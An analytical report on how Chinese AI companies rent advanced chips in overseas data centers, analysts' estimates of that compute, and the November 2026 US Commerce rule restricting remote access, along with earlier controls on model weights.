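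Chinese companies increasingly use domestic chips to run finished models. They also use the Southeast Asian data centers to serve customers outside China, where both Alibaba and ByteDance want a larger share of the cloud market.

Chinese developers differ in how much they depend on foreign data centers. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says Moonshot and Alibaba rely on them more heavily than others, Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Zhipu and DeepSeek have worked with the Chinese manufacturer Huawei to adapt their models to its Ascend chips. DeepSeek also built up a sizeable stock of Nvidia chips before the US bans took effect, and people familiar with the company said in 2025 that it trained its models in China.

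### How many chips

Analysts usually count computing power, or "compute", in H100-equivalents to add up chips of different strengths. ChinaTalk divides each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. A B200 then counts as about 2.5 H100s and an H20 as about 0.15. The measure ignores memory, so it undervalues the H20, which runs trained models well.

ChinaTalk estimated in April that Chinese companies were renting about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, and revised the estimate in November. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gave only a lower and an upper bound. In October the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access would supply about 24 percent of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and 31 percent a year later (iG, *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips*, 2026). Sigrid Wang of Hutong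 Research, a Chinese advisory firm, put the share at roughly 30 percent (The Straits Times, *Jensen Huang is back*).

| Estimate | Rented by Chinese companies, in H100-equivalents | Share of China's AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million (range 0.6 to 1.8 million) | More than a third |
| King, May 2026 | Between 670,000 and 9 million | None given |
| IFP, October 2026, for the end of 2026 | About 1 million | 24 percent |
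| IFP, October 2026, for the end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 31 percent |
| Hutong Research, November 2026 | None given | About 30 percent |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million | About a fifth, or a third of what can train the most advanced models |

ChinaTalk reached its April figure with a Monte Carlo simulation. The author used tender documents and press reports to assign a range of plausible values to each known or suspected source of rented chips, then added a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. The largest uncertainty was a cluster in Johor that involves ByteDance and Oracle. The simulation repeatedly drew a random value for each input and added them up, and the estimate is the median of the totals. This method shows how uncertainty in the inputs affects the total, but the multiplier for undiscovered rentals is still a guess that simulation can't improve.

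King estimated a lower and an upper bound on the number of chips Chinese companies rent abroad. For the lower bound, she added up the rentals that journalists and companies had reported. For the upper bound, she started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip makers sold from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not rent out computing power left about 16 million. Subtracting the chips set aside for leading US developers such as OpenAI left about 11 million, and a closer look at the remaining buyers reduced that to about 9 million. Chinese companies would reach the upper bound only if they rented nearly all the computing power on the world market that the leading US developers did not use. King thinks the true number is probably close to 670,000, if the press reports are accurate.

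IFP added up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud capacity, then projected them forward by assuming that earlier trends would continue. Its forecast of 2.8 million rented H100-equivalents for the end of 2027 therefore does not account for the November 2026 rule. The research firm SemiAnalysis had expected slower growth. It predicted that foreign leasing by China's largest cloud companies would double by 2029, but it measured their leases in electrical power, and newer chips do more computing per watt.

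### Why the estimates differ

Analysts' counts of rented chips differ less than their percentages, because they disagree more about the total. ChinaTalk put China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April. IFP expected 4.6 million by the end of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. ChinaTalk's November estimate of 1.2 million rented chips, a fifth of the total, implies about 6 million overall. Its estimate of rented chips had risen since April, but the share had fallen from more than a third.

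Chinese-made and smuggled chips account for most of the gap between the April and October totals. In April, ChinaTalk counted about 904,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese-made chips and 452,000 of smuggled ones. IFP expected Chinese-made chips to reach 1.7 million by the end of the year, according to *الصين تلجأ إلى استئجار رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للالتفاف على القيود الأمريكية*, a summary of Australian reporting by the Syrian news agency SANA. IFP attributed 22 percent of the total, or about 1 million, to smuggling. Part of the increase comes from eight more months of production and purchases, and part from different assumptions about smuggling.

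Estimates of smuggling are very uncertain, so the share of China's compute that comes from rented chips is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. With ChinaTalk's April figures for everything else, rented chips would make up 38 percent of China's compute at the low end of that range and 26 percent at the high end. The share varies even more across ChinaTalk's own range for rented chips, from about 25 percent to about 50 percent.

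ChinaTalk checked its April total with a separate method in a companion article, also titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. The article estimates that China's AI services and training runs need about 558,000 H100-equivalents, and assumes that 20 percent of China's chips are in use at any given time. That gives a total of 2.8 million, almost exactly the number from the chip count. But the agreement is weak evidence, because the article's plausible range for the percentage in use is 10 to 30, which would put the total anywhere from 1.9 million to 5.6 million.

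In November, ChinaTalk put rented chips at a fifth of China's total compute and a third of its compute useful for training. Training an advanced model takes thousands of fast chips working together in one place, and much of China's compute does not meet that description. According to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, even Huawei's flagship Ascend 910C is slightly worse than Nvidia's H20 for training. Smuggled Nvidia chips are stronger, but Nvidia will not service them. Rented chips are mostly recent Nvidia models in very large clusters, so they make up a larger share of training compute. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs that six leading models from four Chinese developers used Blackwell chips. The developers could only have rented or smuggled those chips.

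A count by ownership gives a much smaller number for China. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of leading AI chips sold in recent years. That figure excludes rented chips because they belong to someone else.

### Why outsiders cannot check

Cloud providers and data-center developers rarely reveal who their customers are or how much each one uses, and Chinese companies disclose very little, as IFP points out. Some Chinese companies also rent through intermediaries. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what percentage of their computing power serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say. King knows of no provider that shares the figure with the US government.

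Large data centers are easier to observe than their tenants. Using Epoch AI's data on individual sites, the newsletter ChinaTalk calculated that sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026, and inferred that the tenants are likely Chinese. Natixis also could not identify every tenant in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Counting only known owners and tenants, it linked 32 percent of the capacity in operation to China. The figure would be 63 percent if every unknown tenant were Chinese.

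The providers know more, but their information is incomplete. A tenant may be a shell company or may pass the capacity on to someone else, and a Chinese developer can split its work among several data centers so that no single provider sees all of it. A complete count would require reports from every provider and some way of tracing tenants to their ultimate owners.

### Should the United States control cloud access?

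Advocates of control argue that it makes little sense to ban selling a chip but allow renting it, since a company can train the same model either way. Tan reports that at least eleven Chinese entities with links to the state have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. Representative Lawler has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls, and in April 2026 the House Select Committee on China urged Congress to pass his bill. Rented chips are less useful than owned ones for some purposes, since an autonomous weapon cannot depend on a server abroad. Rental is also easier to stop, because a cloud operator can cut off a customer but nobody can recall a chip that is already in China. But remote access is good enough for training advanced models and analyzing intelligence.

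The best argument for restraint rests on that difference between renting and selling. As long as Chinese developers rely on rented chips, Washington can threaten to cut them off, and it can carry out the threat quickly if Chinese AI becomes more dangerous. Tan observes that it can use this threat only once. Using it early would give up leverage for a modest gain and push China to speed up its own chipmaking. It could also invite retaliation. In 2025, after the United States extended its controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies, China restricted exports of rare earths. China makes 93 percent of the world's rare-earth magnets, which the US defense industry needs.

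Cutting off a tenant does not take back the models it has already trained, which weakens this argument. The threat of a cutoff also loses force as China makes more of its own chips, and IFP expects Chinese production to add 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2027. Waiting has therefore reduced US leverage, which is a good reason to act while Chinese companies still need the rented chips. That does not settle how much to restrict, because the authority to control rentals can give Washington leverage even if it does not use all of that authority.

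Some opponents of controls argue that US intelligence agencies could learn about Chinese developers through American cloud companies, which are technically able to monitor their customers' work. This argument applies better in Virginia than in Johor, where the operators of the largest known sites with Chinese tenants, DayOne and Bridge Data Centres, are not American cloud companies. The government could also gather information by requiring providers to identify their customers and report large rentals, without banning any rentals. ChinaTalk's April article called for such a rule, partly because its author had to guess without that information.

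Nvidia argues that wide access to American chips keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Tan warns that if the rules become too burdensome, data centers in Southeast Asia may switch to Chinese chips, and governments there may follow Chinese technical standards. For now, China has few chips to offer them. SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, is running at 98 percent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. Supporters of controls reply that keeping Chinese developers as customers also helps them compete with American AI companies, which would lose much more if Chinese models matched theirs at a lower price.

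American AI companies have their own interest in this debate. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and supports tighter controls, contends that limited compute holds those developers back, and that they have stayed close by exploiting gaps in export controls and by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. IFP's estimates support part of this claim. They suggest that the US advantage in training compute, about 16 to 1, would produce a lead of about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation cuts this lead roughly in half. By those estimates, controls on renting chips would widen the gap in compute but would not address distillation, the largest single source of China's catching up.

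Much of the harm from restrictions would fall on the countries that host the data centers. According to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*, most analysts expect Malaysia to lose the most because it has gained the most from the building boom. Providers would also have to check their tenants, since BIS already struggles to police hardware exports. Tan suggests limiting these burdens by auditing only known affiliates of Entity List companies and customers who rent more than a certain amount of computing power.

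A threshold would probably catch most of the compute that matters. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells are enough to adapt an advanced model, but far too few to train a new one. ChinaTalk found that about 94 percent of the foreign compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, two of them DayOne's and one Bridge's, so regulators could start with a handful of operators. The smaller cloud companies would be harder to deal with, because analysts know least about them and a tenant could avoid a threshold by spreading its work among them.

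## The November 2026 rule on remote access

On November 16, 2026, BIS released an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", that makes companies supplying or holding advanced chips abroad responsible for who rents them. It took effect on November 19, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027. The rule creates a new end-use control, under which a foreign data center may need a license for its chips because of the customers it serves, but it does not redefine renting as an export. It also adds five countries to the restricted destinations, tightens the requirements for chip factories, and rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including a control on the weights of trained AI models.

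BIS (2026) announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, but did not explain the attribution. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale takes BIS's wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. This fits with ChinaTalk's account, in which Commerce was already under pressure over the Megaspeed affair and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, faced accusations of stalling a crackdown on chip diversion. BIS still has to decide the license applications and investigate violations of the rule.

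### Who needs a license

The new control is section 744.24 of the EAR. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has knowledge that they are going to a foreign data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. The requirement also covers related software and technology, and servers containing the chips. A customer's nationality depends on where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so the Hangzhou company's Frankfurt subsidiary counts as Chinese. No license exceptions apply. BIS will review applications case by case but has not stated what factors it will consider. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) interprets case-by-case review as openness to granting licenses.

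The control covers access provided "to or for" these companies, which brings in intermediaries. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS explains in the preamble that a customer from another country can trigger the requirement if it trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in that training or provides models to such a company. A Chinese developer therefore cannot avoid the rule by paying a Singapore firm to rent the chips and run the training. Read literally, the part about providing models could even affect a French developer that rents 1,000 H100s in Sweden and sells subscriptions to the Frankfurt subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker. It is unclear how much of the French developer's computing power would count toward the threshold.

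An operator also cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's computing across several buildings. BIS adds up the computing power at "linked data centers", even if the link is purely digital. Greenberg Traurig describes these as sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Chips that arrived years ago can also need a license. If a data center starts providing Chinese customers with more than the threshold, BIS counts the change as an in-country transfer, an idea it had tried out in its May 2025 policy statement. Whoever owns, operates or holds the chips must get the license, even if they had no part in importing them. WilmerHale notes that BIS made no exception for foreign data centers run by American companies.

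### What sellers have to ask

Section 744.24 depends on what the seller knows, and BIS has made it much harder for sellers to claim they did not know. The agency expects a seller to obtain information about how the data center checks its customers, and to be able to produce that information. Those checks must establish whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the customers. If the data center refuses to answer or cannot, that is a red flag. Unless the seller resolves it before shipping, BIS presumes that the seller knew about a prohibited use.

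According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier that ships chips without needing a license must also tell the recipient that a license will be required if the recipient later provides Chinese customers with more than the threshold amount of computing power. This notice makes it hard for a foreign operator to claim that it did not know about the restriction.

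BIS also limited the de minimis rule, under which the EAR normally do not apply to a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a reseller cannot use the de minimis rule for a server containing controlled American chips if there is knowledge of a prohibited data-center use anywhere in the supply chain. BIS can also notify an individual company that it needs a license when BIS sees an unacceptable risk that particular items will end up in a data center with a prohibited use.

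### The threshold in chips

The H100's exact TPP is 15,832, slightly less than the figure calculated from rounded data-sheet numbers. Dividing the 12 million threshold by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 757 H100s are below the threshold and 758 are above it. National Law Review made the same calculation for other hardware. Nvidia sells its newer chips mostly in racks of 72, called NVL72.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
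|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This limit is less than half the 26.9 million TPP a year that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive without a license. Tencent's agreement for 15,000 B200s in Japan, at 540 million TPP, is 45 times the new threshold. Even the 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech used in Indonesia would total about seven times the threshold if they were all B200s. The rule therefore covers nearly every major lease that journalists have reported, as well as many leases used to serve finished models to users.

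The threshold is an odd fit for rentals because TPP measures how fast chips can work, while rental customers pay for time. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for one day a month has access to 15.8 million TPP and is over the limit, while one that rents 750 H100s all year is under it, despite getting more than twenty times as much computing done. The rule does not seem to provide for averaging over time, so BIS may have to explain how it will count customers whose use varies.

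### One data center with two Chinese customers

Suppose a Japanese company owns 2,000 H100s in Osaka. It bought them in 2024, when no license was necessary, and it rents 500 of them to the Hangzhou company. That is 7.9 million TPP, below the 12 million threshold. In January 2027 the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company asks to rent another 300, or 4.7 million TPP, which would bring the total to 12.7 million. BIS's wording refers to access for "companies", in the plural, and WilmerHale takes it to mean the total that all covered companies receive. On that reading, the Japanese owner would need a license before giving the second customer access, even though the chips stay in Osaka. It would not need one if it offered 257 chips instead of 300.

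Even as BIS now interprets it, the older headquarters rule would not stop this rental, because it requires a customer to use more than half of the data center and the two Chinese tenants together use only 40 percent. In a small data center, the old rule can apply when the new one does not. If the Hangzhou company rents 300 of the 500 H100s in a Kyoto data center, it is the primary user under the old rule, although its 4.7 million TPP is far below the new threshold. Suppliers now have to apply both tests.

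If the Osaka owner takes on both customers and then orders 500 more H100s for a Japanese university, the supplier appears to need a license for those too. Section 744.24 applies to items destined for a data center that provides more than the threshold to Chinese customers, whichever customer the new chips will serve. Morrison Foerster therefore advises operators with several sites to consider keeping customers from D:5 countries and Macau separate from the others. Moving the Beijing company's subsidiary to a second site in Fukuoka would help only if the two sites did not share resources and workloads.

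The outcome also depends on honest answers. If the subsidiary presents itself as an independent Singapore start-up and the owner's checks fail to identify its parent company, the owner will report that 500 chips are in Chinese use. If a supplier reasonably believes this figure, it lacks knowledge and needs no license for the university's order.

### Existing contracts and recommendation systems

Many of the large leases in Southeast Asia were already running when the rule appeared. Under section 744.24(b)(3), a data center that already provided significant computing power to customers from D:5 countries or Macau must obtain a license within 90 days of the effective date, by February 17, 2027, to continue, or it may "face future export restrictions". Legal 500 notes that BIS has not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time but has no answer when the 90 days end. This is likely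 to happen, because BIS's processing times have risen sharply over the last few years, according to ChinaTalk. BIS expects the rule to add about a hundred applications a year.

A data center needs no license under section 744.24 for computing power that it provides exclusively for a "commercial recommender system", as long as someone files a report with BIS. The term covers tools that only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, such as the system that chooses the next video in a social media feed. A system that generates text, images, video or software does not qualify, even if it also makes recommendations.

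ByteDance is the most obvious beneficiary of the exception, since it runs TikTok and is probably the main customer of DayOne, which operates the two largest sites in Johor. The analyst Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that a broad application of the exception would make it "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". The definition is narrow, but compliance is hard to check because the chips that rank videos can also train language models, and cloud providers say they generally do not look at what their customers run.

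Mixed use is another difficulty. Suppose the Beijing company's 300 chips in Osaka only recommended products, while the Hangzhou company's 500 trained a language model. Greenberg Traurig describes an exclusion for computing power provided exclusively for recommendations, which suggests that the 300 chips would not count. WilmerHale's summary seems to require that the data center provide computing power only for recommendation systems, in which case the owner might not benefit from the exclusion at all. An operator would want to settle this with BIS before signing the second customer.

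### Five countries and the United Arab Emirates

The rule also requires suppliers to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within these countries, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS said the five present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Chips for a data center in Johor therefore need a license even if all its customers are Malaysian, while chips for the same data center in Osaka would not. Legal 500 puts the total number of countries covered by a license requirement at about 45. The Secretary of Commerce can add more after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

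Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this license, but the supplier must send BIS a report by the first business day of the following month. The report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, any further end users, the destination, the product and its TPP, the quantity and the date. Most license exceptions are unavailable for the five countries, according to a separate National Law Review article on the rule (2026).

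Oracle can thus send chips to its site in Batam, Indonesia, without a destination-based license, but it still needs a license under section 744.24 if the site provides more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers. BIS has lacked a regular list of where American companies install advanced chips in the region, and the reports could provide one. They would not show who rents those chips afterwards.

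The November rule keeps the looser treatment that the United Arab Emirates received in July 2026, when BIS moved the country to the A:5 group of close partners and let its government and certain companies receive advanced chips without a license. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), that change carried out a May 2025 cooperation agreement in which the UAE promised matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Most other transfers of advanced chips to or within the country need a license, but BIS presumes that it will approve them. The approved companies are still subject to section 744.24, so a license-free shipment to Abu Dhabi can become a violation if the recipient rents the chips to a large Chinese customer.

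BIS also intends to pressure governments. It said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule and listed possible consequences, including import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status under US export controls. Import restrictions could hurt Malaysia or Thailand far more than losing some chip shipments.

### Chip factories

A Chinese company that could neither buy nor rent Nvidia chips might design its own and have a foreign factory make them. The January 2025 rule had let factories and packaging companies overcome the presumption that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a. They could do this for any designer by following specified checks, such as attesting to the chip's transistor count.

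The November rule removes those routes if the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of the restricted country groups or the five newly added countries. These designers generally need BIS's approval. Factories and packagers now also need a license to ship such chips to any country if the designer is neither approved nor authorized, so shipping to a subsidiary in an unrestricted place no longer avoids the license requirement.

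The change affects far more than AI chips, because the presumption covers advanced logic chips in general. ChinaTalk, citing the Financial Times, wrote that TSMC and Samsung had begun pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. ChinaTalk expects BIS to approve most phone chips, though slowly. The Straits Times called the measures a ban on Chinese designers using foreign foundries, which overstates them, since BIS can still grant licenses.

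The rule can also affect chip designers in friendly countries, although its stated target is China and other embargoed countries. Holland & Knight warns that companies headquartered outside the A:1 and A:5 country groups and Taiwan cannot become authorized designers. Israel, which has a large chip-design industry, is outside both groups, so its designers face immediate disruption unless BIS had already approved them.

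### The dispute over legal authority

BIS issued the entire rule under the existing ECRA, without the Remote Access Security Act, which it had supported. The agency's authority looks strongest for new shipments, which are exports or reexports under any reading of the law.

Changes of use are more open to challenge. The EAR already treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as an in-country transfer. But in the Osaka example, the 300 chips may train language models for the Beijing company just as they did for a Japanese one, in the same racks and under the same owner. Their use has changed only if "use" includes the remote customer's nationality. WilmerHale thinks the rule appears to extend BIS's authority to a service provided by non-US persons, although BIS had advised since 2009 that providing computing capacity was outside the EAR.

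The 90-day provision has the weakest legal basis. A data center whose chips, customers and contracts stay the same does not export or transfer anything. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition a license would lift. This may explain BIS's choice of penalty. BIS can restrict future shipments to an operator that continues without a license, even if it could not fine the operator for the rental itself.

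BIS also now says that its 2023 headquarters rule already covered data centers whose main remote user is a Chinese company, according to WilmerHale and National Law Review. In the preamble, quoted by Holland & Knight, BIS writes that the control "is not, and has never been limited" to shipments that go to such companies as consignees or end users. BIS's reading fits a Chinese company that pays for chips through an intermediary, because the intermediary plainly buys them "for" that company. It is harder to apply to a tenant, since the 2023 text does not mention a 50 percent share and operators could point to the 2009 opinion.

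Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". The May 2025 policy statement also counts against them, because it tied the need for a license to knowledge of a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. It did not include a general requirement for data centers with a Chinese main tenant, though that would have been an obvious thing to include. BIS has called for companies to report themselves, but a company that reports an old lease accepts BIS's interpretation, and one that stays silent risks a penalty if the interpretation holds up.

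This may not lead to a lawsuit soon. A foreign data center that depends on Nvidia chips has little to gain from suing BIS, which decides on its next shipment. An American cloud company with a large Chinese customer abroad would be more likely to sue, although it also needs BIS's goodwill.

### Gaps in the rule

Analysts quoted by The Straits Times said the regulations were clearly rushed and contained several drafting errors. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not define "remote access", which is in its title, or the "significant" computing power that triggers the 90-day deadline, though BIS apparently means the 12 million threshold.

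The lack of a definition of remote access matters most for customers who don't rent specific chips. On a managed platform, the provider runs many customers' work on the same machines. A Chinese company may use 2,000 chips for a minute and none for the next hour, so it is hard to say how much aggregate TPP it has access to. BIS's concern about models supplied to Chinese companies suggests that it wants the rule to cover these platforms, but operators cannot work out from that how the rule applies to them.

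The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States. National Law Review notes that even the duty to question customers concerns only a "foreign data center", and that BIS's explanation refers to data centers outside the United States. Section 744.24 does not apply if the Hangzhou company rents 10,000 H100s in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this, but BIS would probably need a new statute to control such rentals.

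For now, the largest American cloud companies are unlikely to rent to Chinese companies that compete with them, according to The Straits Times. Smaller providers may be less cautious. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal, in a story republished by Hindustan Times, that Chinese AI companies were already looking for ways to use data centers in the United States and Europe through local entities without obvious ties to China. They said this would be risky and that clusters large enough to train new models would be hard to find.

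The rule's most serious practical weakness is its handling of front companies. BIS requires checks on direct and indirect ownership to keep companies from avoiding the control "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". But the presumption of knowledge arises when a data center cannot or will not answer the questions these checks raise, and a well-prepared front company can supply the answers. The checks also use a different test from the license requirement. A data center must look for Chinese ownership or control, while the license requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. If BIS is not, a Singapore company with a large Chinese minority shareholder would turn up in the checks but need no license.

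A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centers with different owners and stay below the threshold at every one. Those 7,000 H100s would be useful for running finished models for customers and for adapting existing ones, but much less useful for training a new leading model, because the chips would not be in one place. If the company joined the ten sites over its own network, BIS might argue that they had become linked data centers, but each operator would have to know about the other nine.

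### First reactions

Within days, bankers began to reassess a plan to finance Nvidia chips for Aolani Cloud, which supplies ByteDance, a person familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal. An Aolani spokesman said the company was working to make sure it complied. Lenders may enforce the rule quite effectively, since they care whether a tenant can keep paying for several years, and an operator without a license cannot promise that.

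Alibaba warned on November 19 that the rule could affect some of its plans to build data centers abroad and said it was still assessing the consequences. A day earlier, Tencent president Martin Lau told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect when Tencent could train its next models. Lau also expects all Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the longer run, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. These companies have an interest in how Washington and Beijing see the rule, but a company usually has reason to be sincere when it tells its own shareholders to expect delays.

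Chinese chipmakers cannot replace the rented chips quickly. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, far fewer than its customers want. Epoch AI found that one of China's largest data centers, in Inner Mongolia, holds many of these chips but has only about 7 percent of the computing power of the largest American one. People familiar with DeepSeek told the Wall Street Journal that the company was training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. If it succeeds, that would suggest that a Chinese developer can do large-scale training without Nvidia chips, though Huawei would still have to make enough chips for other developers.

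China's Ministry of Commerce called the rule an abuse of export controls. Beijing accused Washington of "economic coercion" and said it would take the steps needed to protect its interests. Leah Fahy, an economist at Capital Economics, suggested that China might first appeal directly to President Trump and then retaliate, for example by tightening its controls on critical minerals.

Singapore's government said it was studying the measure and talking to affected companies. Lim Siew Khee, an analyst at the brokerage CGS International, expects investors to hold back on AI projects into 2027, mainly in Malaysia and Thailand, until they know how BIS will handle licenses. Demand from local businesses and governments should sustain broader data-center investment.

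### How much time the rule could gain

ChinaTalk modeled how much the restrictions on renting could delay China, in months of compute delay. This is how much later Chinese companies would reach a given amount of computing power than they would without the rule. The model counts only chips in clusters of more than 2,000, including chips rented abroad.

The result depends mainly on what share of the rented computing power the rule stops. Each additional 10 percentage points increases the delay by the end of 2028 by a little more than a month. If the effect grows evenly, a gain of about six months for the United States would require the rule to stop a little under 60 percent of what Chinese companies rent.

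That is possible, but BIS would have to be fairly strict. According to ChinaTalk, the rule's legal scope covers nearly all of the visible rented computing power that Chinese companies can use for advanced models. How much of this the rule stops depends on how many licenses BIS approves and how much computing power leaks through intermediaries. If BIS licensed a quarter of the computing power and a quarter of the rest leaked, the rule would stop about 56 percent, enough for a delay of around six months. If BIS licensed half and half of the rest leaked, the rule would stop only 25 percent, for a delay of less than three months.

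ChinaTalk doubts that Commerce will enforce the rule firmly, partly because a week after the rule came out, President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive over the Megaspeed affair. Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis was more confident and said the rule would block most remote access by Chinese developers.

A delay in computing power also delays what Chinese models can do by less time. As ChinaTalk acknowledges, Chinese developers can copy proven methods, train on the outputs of stronger models or obtain stolen models. They would still need large numbers of chips to run those models for users, and the threshold is low enough to cover many of the data centers where they would rent the chips.

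## Controls on AI models and on who may use them

A foreign company that wants advanced AI does not always need chips. It can also use a model that an American developer has already trained, and there are three things it might get from that developer:

- the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone with a copy run the model on their own computers;
- answers, which the model produces on the developer's machines and which travel back over the internet, either to an app or through an application programming interface (API), a channel for customers' own software;
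- training material for distillation, if the user collects enough of those answers to train another model on them.

| What the user gets | Export rules that have covered it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Classification 4E091, which BIS issued in January 2025 and never enforced | No control written for weights |
| Answers over the internet | A Commerce Department order on two Anthropic models, from June 12 to June 30, 2026 | No general license requirement |
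| Answers as training material | None | Some AI companies restrict it in their terms of service |

### The control on model weights

A file of weights is easy to copy, and nobody can switch off a copy that has reached another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on this argument in January 2025 when it issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule created a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Later training, such as fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model), counted toward the total, but gathering and sorting the training data did not.

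BIS aimed the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations at a handful of developers. At the H100's theoretical peak of about 990 trillion operations per second, 10,000 H100s would need almost four months to reach it, and real training runs are slower. With 750 H100s, roughly what a data center can now provide to Chinese companies without a license, it would take more than four years.

Sending such weights to any other country required a license. BIS would presume approval for 18 partner countries, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, and denial for everyone else. Companies from the United States and those partners could use a license exception to keep weights anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries if they met security conditions. An American developer could therefore have stored a model in Singapore to serve customers there. A license requirement does not prevent theft, but the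 security conditions would have kept weights out of data centers where they were easy to steal.

BIS did not restrict online use, reasoning that people abroad could benefit from the best models through apps and APIs without holding the weights. Releasing weights to foreign employees would normally have been a deemed export, but BIS exempted such releases by American companies and companies from the partner countries. A Chinese engineer at an American AI company, for example, could work with the weights without a license.

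The control did not apply to published weights. BIS knew of no published model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it thought open weights helped small companies, safety researchers and governments studying the risks. As a result, a developer would have needed a license, which BIS would presumably have refused, to give its weights to one company in Poland, but it could have published them for the whole world, including China's armed forces.

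BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, since there would be no reason to steal a model when a better one was free. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. Companies that adapted a published model got an additional training allowance of 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. For example, if the best published model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations and a company privately trained it for another 3 × 10²⁵, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold, and the additional training would exceed the allowance of 2.25 × 10²⁵. The company would have needed a license to send the new weights abroad, but not if it had stopped at 2 × 10²⁵ additional operations.

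### Models trained abroad

BIS extended the control to models trained outside the United States through a new foreign direct product rule, section 734.9(l) of the EAR. The weights of a closed model above the threshold were subject to the EAR if the model was trained in a data center abroad that used chips subject to the EAR, no matter who trained it.

The control on model weights would have mattered a good deal for rented chips. Suppose the Hangzhou company had trained a closed model above the threshold on H100s in Johor. Renting the chips was lawful, but bringing the weights home would have been a reexport to China, for which BIS would have presumptively denied a license. National Law Review counts the restrictions on models among those that would have limited the sale of computing power to China. The company could still have avoided the control by publishing the weights, as many Chinese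 developers do, or by leaving them in Johor and using the model over the internet.

BIS addressed data centers inside the United States by adding a red flag. If an American cloud provider helped the US subsidiary of a company from outside the partner countries train a model above the threshold, the provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. BIS warned that a provider could otherwise be aiding and abetting a violation. The red flag would have given providers a reason to ask even though, under the 2009 advisory opinion, they were not the exporters of what their customers computed.

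None of this took practical effect. Two days before exporters had to start complying in May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026, BIS replaced the worldwide license requirement for chips with narrower ones but removed 4E091 and section 734.9(l) without replacing them, according to Holland & Knight.

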